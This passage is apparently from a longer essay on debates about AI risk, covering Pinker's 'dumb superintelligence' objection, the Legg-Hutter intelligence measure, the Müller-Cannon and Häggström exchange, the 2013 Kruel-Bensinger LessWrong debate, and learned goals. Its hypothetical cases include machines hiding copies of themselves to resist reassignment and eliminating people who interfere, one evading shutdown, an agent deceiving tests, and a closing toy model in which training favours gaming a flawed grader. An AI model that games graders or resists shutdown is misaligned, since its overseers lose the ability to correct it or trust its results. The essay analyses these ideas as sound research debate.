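The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar objection in September 2017, before Pinker's book came out. Brooks (2017) quoted an unnamed author as saying that a paperclip maximizer might invent incredible technologies but that "its decisions are still just plain dumb". The sentence is from Russell's 2015 essay for Edge, so Russell called the machine's decisions dumb and still thought it dangerous. Brooks replied that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people, and that expecting one was itself "just plain dumb". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, objected to another of Russell's examples, a climate-control system that restores preindustrial carbon dioxide levels by getting rid of all the humans. She argued that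 general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment. Marcus and Davis asked in *Rebooting AI* (2019), as quoted by getAbstract, whether an AI could know enough to turn the universe into paperclips "and yet remain utterly clueless about human values". In a video for Big Think, Marcus said that a machine able to chase people down for the metal in their bodies would have a lot of common sense. He still wanted "some basic values in the machines", so he apparently didn't expect common sense to be enough.

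### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

AI researchers have a well-known definition of intelligence that differs from Pinker's. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals across many different environments, and expresses this idea as a formula.

In their setup, an agent acts and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible. Legg and Hutter considered telling the agent its goal in words, as one would with a person, but decided that this assumed too much, since explaining things doesn't work very well even on a dog. A dog will learn a trick for treats, however, and reward plays the part of the treats. An agent's intelligence is then

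$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

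Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 next, but intelligence tests treat 10 as the right answer.

The formula has no separate term for understanding people. A toy comparison between two agents, one that reads people well and one that takes them literally, shows when this understanding would count. Pretend that each of three environments has a 10-bit program:

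- In a restaurant, the reward depends on whether diners get what they meant to order. The perceptive agent earns 0.9 and the literal one earns 0.4, so understanding people adds 0.5/1,024 to the perceptive agent's score.
- In a sealed factory with nobody inside, the reward depends on how many paperclips the agent makes. Both agents earn 0.8, and understanding people adds nothing.
- In a scrapyard, the reward depends on how much metal the agent gets from guards who will believe a good lie. The perceptive agent earns 0.9 and the literal one earns 0.4, so understanding people adds exactly as much as it did in the restaurant.

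Reading people's intentions therefore counts as intelligence only when it increases the agent's reward, and it counts equally whether the agent uses it to serve people or to cheat them.

The measure has serious faults. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that no program can work out the complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate the measure. The complexities also depend on which basic computer runs the programs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less. A realistic environment with people in it would surely need a program longer than 100 bits, so how an agent behaved in any one restaurant would have almost no effect on its score.

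The measure is also an imperfect defense of the paperclip maximizer, because Legg and Hutter score an agent on whatever reward the environment gives it. A machine that wanted *only* paperclips might score badly at chess because it had no reason to try. Its score wouldn't show whether it could play brilliantly if someone gave it paperclips for winning.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence isn't obviously the right one, and Pinker is free to prefer his own, but we can't predict what a machine will do by choosing between them.

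### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful argument from the meaning of the word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the usual case for AI risk to two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

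Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general intelligence*, the kind people have, only more of it. In the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word is invalid, so they tried to repair this one by using the same meaning throughout.

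If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone whose parents raised them to count grains of sand could come to think this was a waste of a life. A machine that thinks much better than people should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it needs electricity or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this changing the *frame*. An adult does it when they let a small child win at chess because the point is for both of them to have fun.

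They then asked why a machine that could step outside the game couldn't also step outside its goal. They imagined a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, and listed thoughts it can have in the usual story, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off," and thoughts it seemingly can't, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They saw no principled reason for drawing a line between the two.

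This is a much better argument than saying a single-minded machine doesn't deserve to be called intelligent, because it gives a reason to think the ability that makes the machine dangerous would also let it question what it is doing. But one of their own examples points the other way. They compared instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to the commanding general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. The general is better at changing frames than the soldier, but in the example she always does it to win the war, and her skill doesn't make her any more likely to ask whether her side ought to win.

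Müller and Cannon still warned that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They also acknowledged that they might have made a mistake somewhere.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He couldn't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he saw no reason to think general intelligence is separate from instrumental intelligence.

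He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argued, as Bostrom had, that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already had. A paperclip maximizer that considered switching its goal to preserving ecosystems would nearly always decide against it.

In Häggström's exception, an even stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems takes the maximizer prisoner. It offers to build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the maximizer will adopt its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximizer reflects on its goal and rewrites it without any moral insight, because it calculates that accepting the offer will result in more paperclips.

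Häggström thought that Müller and Cannon, in listing thoughts that were out of reach for AlphaGo+++, confused the ability to *consider* a statement with the ability to *conclude* that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, but its greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on the list was that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, this is false, and the machine is right not to believe it. If it means pleasure minus suffering across the world, the machine can see that the statement is true and carry on anyway, because it cares only about Go.

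This answer would fail if there were moral truths that any clever enough mind would discover and then feel compelled to act on. Häggström called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubted it but didn't rule it out. Even if it held, people might not be safe. Bostrom had considered the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have a moral reason to replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

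Häggström's reply is convincing about a machine that judges everything by a definite final goal, but less convincing about whether advanced machines will be like that. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been to maximize paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This protects the thought experiment much as Pinker's definition protects his objection, because no machine that turned away from paperclips could count as a counterexample. Häggström admitted that his answer was somewhat circular, since it assumed that stable final goals are possible.

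He also suggested that people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A machine might be in the same position. Using comments from Armstrong, Häggström described a middle possibility in which only some goals survive a machine's reflection. Developers would then have to find out which goals last and try to start the machine near a good one.

### What is left without the word "intelligent"

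A simple way to test Pinker's definition is to describe the machine without the word "intelligent". Armstrong treats "intelligent" as a synonym for "efficient", because he cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not whether it fits somebody's definition of intelligence. In its answer to Davis, MIRI says the worry is about power, and that "intelligence" is as good a name as any for power that doesn't depend on physical strength. Legg and Hutter's companion paper, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), describes agents that score high on their measure as "very powerful and adaptable".

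Calling the paperclip maximizer stupid doesn't make it any less dangerous if it can still design a virus, imitate a company director's voice on the phone, and copy itself to another data center before anyone cuts the power. Garry Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue, and would have lost whether or not Deep Blue counted as intelligent. A critic who thinks the maximizer would be too stupid to do such things has to show what limit on its abilities would prevent it.

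This settles the question of definition but doesn't answer the prediction by Brooks, Marcus and Davis that a machine able to outwit humanity would understand human beings. They are probably right about that. An answer to them has to explain how a machine could understand people perfectly well and harm them anyway, and the reply that it would know but not care does this.

Mitchell's argument also still applies after the change of wording, and it is harder to answer because it is about values as well as knowledge. She thinks that human intelligence cannot be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals by living in human society. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, she added evidence that human thought is closely tied to the rest of the nervous system. If she is right, anything capable enough to defeat humanity would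 already have acquired decent values, so a paperclip maximizer could not exist.

Mitchell wrote that she couldn't prove this, and nearly all her evidence comes from human beings. Pinker warned against mistaking a circuit in the brain of "a certain species of primate" for the nature of intelligence. He was talking about the urge to dominate, but the warning applies equally to kindness. Mitchell may well be right that a machine's goals will develop along with its other abilities instead of being inserted by engineers. But growing up in human society doesn't reliably produce good values even in humans. Successful con artists, for example, have common sense and excellent social judgment, and they use both to rob people.

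## What the popular claims took from the 2013 debate

Pinker's complaint about machines that are brilliant in some ways and imbecilic in others sounds a lot like Loosemore's complaint about a superintelligence that can't see what is wrong with a dopamine drip. But another critic in the 2013 debate had already come much closer than Loosemore to the claim that nobody would build such a machine, so the popular claims weren't necessarily just Loosemore's argument simplified through repetition.

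### Kruel's robot student

The other critic was Alexander Kruel, a blogger who had been arguing with LessWrong's regulars for years. He posted as XiXiDu in the comments on Bensinger's September 2013 essay, where Bensinger used his real name.

Kruel started from a test that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes as human students do, and earns a degree. Kruel granted that such a robot might try to kill a student who blocked its way to a classroom, and would only be following its program. But its builders would then have failed to predict what their program would do, and he saw no reason to expect them to predict everything else correctly. During the fight, the robot might mistake its own arm for the student's and break it, and it would have to avoid a huge number of such accidents to earn a degree. Kruel thought that not strangling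 classmates was no harder than taking the stairs instead of jumping from the fourth floor. He compared the machine his opponents feared to a self-driving car that never damages itself in a crash but somehow runs over as many people as possible.

He called this the "dumb superintelligence" argument, echoing the title of Loosemore's essay, but it differs from Loosemore's argument that the machine would contradict itself. Kruel's robot can be perfectly consistent. His doubts are about its builders, whose carelessness would ruin the robot long before it threatened anyone else.

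Kruel's argument is good if the builders' mistakes are never corrected, or if all of them are equally likely to be corrected. But a robot with a broken arm misses classes, so it has a reason to avoid breaking its arm again. It has no such reason to avoid strangling someone if it still gets to class on time, because it has done well by its own standard. The builders would notice a dead student, so the argument does work for faults that visible.

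### Selection by research and the market

Kruel also argued that an AI would come out of research and development, not be pulled at random from the space of possible minds. Each generation would have to beat rival products at "Understand What Humans Mean" and "Do What Humans Mean" to survive the laboratory and then the market. If a design tended to take extreme measures for whatever goal it was given, researchers would notice while the machine was still too weak to fool them. They would fix or drop the design, so it would never become clever enough to work out what they wanted to see and deceive them.

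Kruel thought a desire to survive and to gather unlimited resources would be an extra feature that somebody would have to want and then implement correctly. He found it absurd that people would build a machine that prepared for tic-tac-toe by taking over the universe and constructing Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy. In another LessWrong comment, probably also Kruel's, the writer asks who would design a machine to choose at random between interpretations of "make people happy", and answers, "Nobody." The writer adds that an AI that thought the protein-folding problem was about folding protein bars could not take over the world.

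Bensinger replied that nobody expected people to *want* an unfriendly superintelligence; they would want a program that turned out to be one. He agreed that AI would come from research and markets, but thought a machine that beat its rivals at satisfying our short-term desires would not, by default, satisfy our long-term ones. A tutoring program that hands out answers, for example, may get better reviews than one that makes pupils work. As for tic-tac-toe, he said Dyson spheres would be a pretty good way to beat more people at more games. Nobody has to add a desire for resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

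Another commenter described a machine whose only goal is to compute 1+1. It gives its owners the correct answer, 2, but calculates a 0.00000000000000017 probability that it is wrong. If the answer is right, nothing more it does can help, so it acts only on the tiny chance of an error. It expects its owners to give it a new goal soon, which would end its checking, so it hides copies of itself around the world, and the copies get rid of everyone who might interfere. The commenter admitted that this fault is easy to fix by counting the job as done above a set probability, but thought other simple goals would have similar hidden faults. The writer who had joked about protein bars called this the most convincing reply he could recall getting.

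The obvious objection, that nobody would put a world-conquering intelligence into a calculator, was more persuasive in 2013 than it is now, when companies sell one general-purpose model for arithmetic, programming and nearly everything else. But the story also depends on a machine that keeps maximizing a probability after it has answered, and Kruel doubted that anyone could make such a machine work outside very limited circumstances.

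### Bensinger's four kinds of failure

To answer the argument about the robot's arm, Bensinger distinguished four ways that a self-improving AI could go wrong:

- **Early failure of intelligence:** the seed AI soon stops improving or breaks down.
- **Late failure of intelligence:** the seed works well, but because of some early wrong turn, it stalls or destroys itself when it is near or past superintelligence.
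- **Early failure of friendliness:** the seed's behavior is clearly not what people want from the outset.
- **Late failure of friendliness:** the seed is a reasonable approximation of a friendly machine, but its values come apart from ours as it grows more capable. It may have damaged its values while rewriting itself, before it knew how to protect them. Or its values may have been slightly wrong all along, and only great power made the error obvious.

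Bensinger accepted much of what Kruel said about early failures, including that builders who let a robot kill people on the way to class probably can't build a superintelligence.

He thought the comparison broke down for late failures, because by then the machine is doing most of the building. Nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to protect its intelligence, but it has no reason to protect its friendliness unless its goal is already friendly. If it notices that its next rewrite could freeze its reasoning a year from now, it has a reason to find and repair the fault, since a frozen machine will get less of whatever it wants, whether that is paperclips or human welfare. But if its goal is slightly wrong, and people will hate the world it makes once it is able to make one, it sees no fault to repair, because that world is excellent by its own standard.

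Kruel said he wasn't sure he understood this. He had claimed that an unfriendly seed would be too stupid to hide its unfriendliness, and he hadn't been discussing friendly seeds that turn unfriendly. But a seed doesn't need to hide a slightly wrong goal if the goal makes no difference in the tests, as with the land planner whose formula didn't include parks.

Late failures are most dangerous if the machine goes from weak to unstoppable before people can react. Kruel thought the probability of a sudden jump from well-behaved narrow programs to general intelligence was negligible. If abilities grow over years, people will see some of these failures while they can still act on them. Bensinger himself said it was extremely speculative how many traps a self-improving machine would meet.

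Bensinger also told Kruel that these doubts might be reasons to think self-improving AI would never arrive, but not reasons to expect it to be friendly if it did. Kruel mostly agreed, answering that he had said "over and over" that AI was an existential risk given all of Bensinger's assumptions. He disputed whether people would ever build a machine that fit those assumptions, and Pinker's objection about builders is of the same kind.

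### Drips, jars and smiley faces

The best evidence that Pinker borrowed from Loosemore is the overlap in their examples. In the Popular Science excerpt, Pinker follows the dam and the paperclips with three scenarios about happiness. Loosemore had quoted versions of the same three, in the same order, on the first two pages of his 2014 paper.

| Scenario | Text that Loosemore quotes | Pinker in 2018 |
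|---|---|---|
| The drip | Marcus: "consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip" | "implant us all with intravenous dopamine drips" |
| The jars | Muehlhauser: "rewire human neurology so that humans are happiest when sitting quietly in jars" | "rewire our brains so we were happiest sitting in jars" |
| The smiley faces | Yudkowsky: "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" | "tile the galaxy with trillions of nanoscopic pictures of smiley-faces" |

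The wording about jars is the strongest evidence of borrowing. Just after quoting Muehlhauser, Loosemore restates the idea as a proposal to "rewire our brains so we are happiest when sitting in bottles". Pinker's sentence has Muehlhauser's jars but otherwise follows Loosemore's restatement almost word for word.

Pinker had probably read Loosemore's paper, then, or something that drew on it. He could also have collected the scenarios separately, since Loosemore complained that they had "gone viral" in documentaries, blogs and articles. Another possible link is Marcus, who was once Pinker's doctoral student and recalls working on a paper with him in a profile quoted by Why Evolution Is True's *Why is Pinker demonized?* (2019). That connection might explain how Pinker knew about the drip, but not how he knew about the jars. The magazine excerpt has no notes, and a citation in the book's endnotes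 would be better evidence than any resemblance in wording.

Loosemore also can't have been Pinker's only source, because his 2014 paper doesn't mention paperclips or a dam.

Even if Pinker took the examples from Loosemore, the argument he attached to them is older. In 2006 Yudkowsky criticized a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, asking whether a neural network that had learned to recognize smiling human faces would also classify a tiny molecular smiley face as one. If it did, a superintelligence motivated by this network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a smiling human face.

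Loosemore quoted this reply and called it "quite reasonable" before making his own argument about logical infallibility. Pinker's sentence about the brilliant and imbecilic AI makes Hibbard's point with more examples. If the popular claim that the machine would be stupid came from these texts, Hibbard's reply is a more likely source than the argument Loosemore built on it. Hibbard wrote the reply seven years before Bensinger's essay.

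### What Pinker left out and what he added

Loosemore's paper is mostly about how people might design an AI. He thought the frightening scenarios all assumed one type, which he called *Canonical Logical AI*. It stores knowledge as explicit statements about the world, each with a degree of truth. Its goals are statements of the same kind, and it plans by maximizing expected utility.

He contrasted this with *swarm relaxation*, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they settle into a state that fits most of them reasonably well. Reading works a bit like this. A smudged letter halfway between an H and an A looks like an H in "THE" and an A in "CAT" because of the letters around it. Loosemore expected the goals of such a machine to work the same way. The dopamine drip would have to fit a mass of loosely connected knowledge about people, so a single number wouldn't be enough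 to select it. He counted people as swarm relaxation intelligences, which gave him about seven billion examples, and he counted no logical AIs with anything like human abilities.

Pinker's excerpt includes none of this, nor Loosemore's checking code, so Pinker's objection is simpler and much broader. His remark about the imbecilic AI applies to any machine, whereas Loosemore was criticizing one family of designs and recommending another, so a reader could ask which family a given machine belongs to.

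Loosemore and Pinker also disagreed about how AI might develop. Loosemore had written a chapter with Goertzel called *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, while Pinker agrees with Kruel on this point and lists runaway self-improvement among the "fantasies" we should put aside.

Pinker's emphasis on gradual development and testing is also closer to Kruel's argument than to Loosemore's. But Pinker and Kruel share no distinctive examples or phrases, and Kruel relied mainly on competition between products, whereas Pinker relied on the habits of engineers and, later, on a century of falling accident rates. That history was already Pinker's subject, so he could have thought to apply it to AI without reading a comment thread.

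The appeal to the meaning of "intelligence" has more of a precedent in Loosemore. He accused Legg and Hutter of trying to "legislate away" the word's ordinary meaning so that they could call a single-minded optimizer intelligent. This was a side issue for Loosemore, who thought such a machine would run into a contradiction whatever anyone called it, but the definition is much more important to Pinker's argument.

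One of Pinker's objections seems to take nothing from Loosemore or Kruel. Häggström quotes Pinker's 2014 comment for Edge that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This objection is about machines that want to dominate us, not machines that misunderstand us. On his website, Muehlhauser lists Häggström's reply to Pinker under "malevolence confusion", along with replies to several other critics who seemed to think the worry was about hostile machines. Pinker repeats the objection in the 2018 excerpt, where he writes that intelligent agents need not become "ruthless conquistadors".

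Pinker then says that people who fear AI found "a new digital apocalypse", the literal-minded genie, once evil robots had become too kitschy to take seriously. He has the order wrong. Bostrom had published the paperclip example in 2003, and Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about smiley faces in 2006, years before Pinker's comment about alpha males. In his 2019 essay, Pinker traced the worry back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had compared learning machines to a "djinnee" in 1950.

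### Marcus in 2012 and 2019

Marcus seems to have changed sides. In 2012 he warned that "almost any easy solution" would give us a genie of the wrong kind, and he praised the "tiny cadre of brave-hearted souls" working on the problem. Loosemore replied that some of these brave souls had invented the terrors or were publicizing them. By 2019 Marcus and Davis were among the skeptics.

The two positions are compatible, though. Marcus's 2012 machine puts everyone on a drip because somebody programmed it to maximize pleasure, and it could do so while understanding human values very well. His later question is about what a powerful machine would know, and he still wanted machines to have some basic values. He had become much more doubtful that a machine could be both so powerful and so ignorant, and he emphasized this doubt more.

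This doesn't look like Loosemore's influence either. Marcus wrote the 2019 book with Davis, who had already made a similar argument in his 2014 review of Bostrom. Marcus's later view resembles Loosemore's only in a general way, and Loosemore would also have said that the machine was contradicting itself.

### Drift or selection

If the popular claims had gradually moved away from Loosemore's argument, there should be intermediate versions that keep the contradiction but lose the details about design. Pinker's word "self-refuting" is perhaps evidence of this. So is Kruel's use of Loosemore's title for an argument about careless builders, which shows how quickly the label lost its original meaning.

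But the dates better fit the explanation that these arguments existed side by side and the easiest to state later became popular. By 2006, Hibbard had made the argument about a machine that is too clever and too stupid at once. Kruel argued in 2013 that research and markets would weed out dangerous designs. Loosemore was still defending his more complicated argument in 2015, when he published the longer version of his paper.

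Loosemore's paper was hard to follow even for specialists. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala (2015) wrote that it made an important point, but that he had "finally understood" it only after extended discussions in a Facebook group about AI safety. By contrast, a magazine reader can immediately follow Pinker's joke about the robot and the waiter.

Many people may also have reached the simple versions without reading the 2013 debate. "Nobody would be stupid enough to build that" is close to the first thing people say when they hear about the paperclip maximizer. LeCun said much the same to Russell about giving a powerful system the wrong goal. He was speaking from experience building AI systems, so he didn't need Kruel or Loosemore to suggest it.

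## Whether goals are written in or learned, and what each version needs

Each of these objections depends on how a machine gets its goals. The contradiction argument works only if the machine actually has the goal its designers described, whether they wrote it in code or produced it by training. If they tried to train a machine to value human happiness and it learned a different goal, it could drug everybody without contradicting itself.

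Jiro's remedy, telling the machine to make paperclips "in the way that I mean", requires a machine that acts on what people tell it. Nobody had a general-purpose machine like that in 2013, but people now routinely type requests into chatbots. A typed request is an input to a network, not the machine's final goal. Training has already formed the tendencies that determine what the network does with the request.

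Bensinger replied that the machine would know what we meant and not care. His argument relied on programmers fixing the seed AI's goal before the AI had learned what they meant. The order is roughly reversed for a language model, which learns a great deal about human wishes from text before its developers start rewarding particular behavior. Anyone who expects a language model not to care what we meant therefore needs a different explanation.

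The popular claim that nobody would choose such a goal applies only if someone chooses the goal. The stupidity claim is about misunderstanding, so it applies only if the machine is given an instruction it could misunderstand. Mitchell's version is instead about how machines learn their goals, because she thinks decent values will come with general ability. Pinker's points about testing and control apply whether goals are written in or learned.

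### Two ways to store a motive

Loosemore asked how a machine would store its goals. His *canonical logical AI* stores them as explicit statements, then breaks each goal into subgoals and the subgoals into actions. He traced this design to the planning programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the early 1960s.

He also required that the symbols that make up the statements contain no hidden machinery that makes combinations of them behave unpredictably, and that an engineer be able to tell what each one stands for. A logical AI could still have a neural network attached, for instance to process camera images, as long as the core that holds the goals stays readable.

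His other design, *swarm relaxation*, has many small elements that adjust to one another, and a single element may not stand for anything in particular. The constraints between the elements are weak, meaning the machine can violate one if that satisfies enough others. Loosemore expected such a machine to have much less "single-point-of-failure" encoding of goals.

A toy calculation shows why he found this reassuring. A machine that counts only pleasure chooses the dopamine drip over music because the drip produces more of it. Suppose instead that the machine adds up everything it associates with each plan. The drip gets +5 for pleasure, −2 because people beg it to stop, −2 because nobody agreed to it, and −2 because parents on a drip can't look after their children, for a total of −1. Music gets +1 for pleasure and nothing else, so the machine plays music. A drip that was twice as pleasant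 might still win, but in many networks of this kind each element's activity has a ceiling, which stops any one consideration from outweighing all the others.

The weakness is that the design depends on numbers it doesn't supply. If the machine learned about drips from material in which nobody ever begged, one of the −2s would be missing. Swarm relaxation explains how a machine could weigh many considerations at once, but not why they would be the ones we care about. Loosemore counted human beings as working examples of the design, but some of them were torturers.

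His critics on LessWrong disagreed about whether the difference in design mattered. One argued that every program executes its code, so some underlying procedure must settle what the machine values, and this procedure is its real, fixed goal. Another answered that unstable systems execute their code too. If a paperclip maximizer crashes because of a bug, nobody concludes that it wanted to crash. I think the second commenter was right that a machine can execute its code without having a stable goal.

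Today's neural networks look much more like the second design. No single number in a language model means "be helpful", and the model's response to a request depends on a mass of context. Unlike the second design, most language models pass text through a fixed series of layers and don't wait for their elements to settle. More importantly, they differ in training. Loosemore thought that explicit utility calculations would play no pivotal role in a swarm machine. They play little obvious role in a finished language model, but a single numerical score drives every adjustment during training. His criticism of logical AI therefore mostly doesn't apply to today's systems, and his optimism about swarms doesn't simply transfer to them.

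### The network trained on smiling faces

Learned goals were in dispute long before 2013. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn from examples to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would not have to define happiness, but they would still hard-wire the learned network into more capable machines as those machines' goal.

Yudkowsky aimed his objection about tiny molecular smiley faces at this proposal. In a 2008 version that Loosemore quotes, he added that the AI would appear to work well during development and fail only once it was smarter than its programmers, because until then it could get a high score only by making actual people smile. In 2011 he argued that even a million training pictures might not help. If none of them shows a molecular smiley face, the simplest rule that sorts them correctly may well count one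 as happy. Even if the trainers managed to exclude molecular smiley faces, the machine would still try to turn all available matter into as many smiling human faces as possible.

Hibbard's reply, that such a clever AI could tell a smiley face from a human one, treats the two parts of his design as one. The intelligent part makes plans, and the hard-wired network scores them. The planner can distinguish the two kinds of face and still make trillions of molecular smiley faces because the network scores them highly. Even a network that can tell the difference may not be enough. If it gives a laughing child 0.99 and a molecular smiley face 0.01, and the machine adds up the scores, a thousand smiley faces score 10, about as much as ten children, and take up far less room.

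Hibbard could have answered that engineers should keep retraining the network as the machine gets smarter, and this would help. A modern language model wouldn't mistake a smiley face for a happy person. But networks still learn the wrong thing when their training examples don't distinguish it from the right one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray, and a game-playing program that learned to run to the right although its makers were rewarding it for collecting a coin.

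Pinker's list of disasters mixes written-in goals with learned ones. He describes the machines at the dam and in the paperclip story as having goals that we gave them, whereas the AI that covers the galaxy in smiley faces had been trained on pictures. He treats all of these as blunders of misunderstanding. But the smiley-face AI had no instruction to misunderstand, and its engineers had chosen a sensible aim.

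### Whether the reply needs a hand-written goal

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett reopened the old argument in a LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He thought people at MIRI had treated specifying human values in a form a machine could use as a major difficulty. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, had illustrated the difficulty with the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron. A broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one will flood the workshop, and Mickey would need to add terms to the score for flooding, killing people, and many other things.

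Barnett pointed out that anyone could now describe an outcome to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and ask whether the outcome was good. He thought its answers were about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Developers could therefore use something like the missing function without writing it out, and he thought this should have made MIRI more optimistic. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of predicting that AI would fail to *understand* human values. He read Bensinger's essay as saying that the genie cares a great deal about the function its makers gave it, but that they gave it the wrong one. If that is the problem, a much better function is a reason for optimism.

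Yudkowsky answered in the comments that MIRI had always been talking about getting values into a machine's preferences, not its predictions. He said the complexity of human values mattered because it made what programmers had to transfer larger and easier to damage. In his view, GPT-4's good answers showed that the model contained information about human values, which he had expected of any sufficiently capable machine.

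Barnett was partly right. The Outcome Pump's user has to foresee the second-story window and the crumbling wall, and Mickey has to foresee the flood, but someone who can ask a model to judge each plan doesn't have to foresee such problems. That removes a real difficulty from the 2007 and 2013 essays, whether or not it was their main point. But a developer who uses the model's judgment as a score is in Hibbard's position, with a learned judge and a second system that searches for whatever the judge rates highly. Training may also fail to give the second system the goal of scoring highly or of doing what the judge approves of.

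So the reply holds without a hand-written utility function, but in a weaker form. A machine can still understand something without caring about it, but Bensinger's reason for *expecting* this, that the programmers had fixed the goal too early, no longer applies. One LessWrong commenter complained that the argument assumed a hand-coded function, and that the "doesn't" in Bensinger's title should have been "might not". That complaint is fair, since people have to find out how often a trained system fails to care.

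### Goals that nobody wrote

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares gave a new reason for pessimism that hardly depends on a badly written goal. They say that engineers grow modern AI instead of crafting it. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside an AI, but not the resulting numbers. Training keeps whatever tendencies led to good scores in the training environment, and many different tendencies could have done that.

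Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced creatures that like sweet food, because sweetness was a good sign of energy in the ancestral environment. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which is very sweet but supplies almost no energy. A taste for it would have been hard to predict by studying those ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly indirect way, and expect it to satisfy them best in a world without us. In this version, the machine knows what its makers wanted, as people know what evolution selected them for.

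In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution couldn't look ahead, whereas developers can watch a model in many situations, including ones designed to expose its faults, and correct particular habits. He also thought the book moved too quickly from the claim that we won't get *exactly* what we train for to the claim that we will get something that wants us gone. People who drink diet soda have departed from what evolution selected for, but most of them still love their children.

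MacAskill's second point is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that small differences become enormous when a very powerful machine maximizes its preferences, as with the land planner that had no term for parks. But a network that has picked up many overlapping habits might not maximize anything. MacAskill's first point depends on whether developers can recognize a bad habit, and they may not be able to if they judge the habit by the same scores that shaped it.

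### A grader that is right 990 times out of 1,000

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 tasks, and an automated grader gives one point for each task it marks as a success. On 990 tasks, the grader rewards what the developers intended. On the other ten, it rewards something else instead, perhaps because a test accepts a program that only appears to work. A policy that does what the developers intended scores 990, while one that does whatever the grader rewards scores 1,000.

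Training favors the second policy, however well both understand the developers' intentions. The advantage is only about 1 percent, but it accumulates. Imagine a simplified procedure that starts with equal amounts of the two policies and multiplies each by its score in every round. After $n$ rounds, the ratio between them is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{990}\right)^{n}$$

which is about 2.7 after 100 rounds and about 152 after 500. Real training uses different arithmetic, but it also builds small advantages into large ones.

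The developers could find and repair the ten bad tasks. Both policies would then score 1,000, so training would not favor either one. The repair wouldn't turn a model that follows the grader into one that follows the developers' intentions.

Following the grader can also lower a model's score. The model has to predict the grader, and a weak model will predict badly. If it guesses wrong on 20 tasks, it scores 980, less than if it had done the work as asked. Following the grader therefore pushes scores higher as models get better at working out how developers score them.

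Nobody in this story chose a bad goal or misunderstood an instruction, so the story avoids both of Pinker's main objections. It is also much milder than the paperclip scenario, because a model that cheats on ten tasks in a thousand is only a nuisance, and its makers would probably still sell it.

### Whether real models follow the grader

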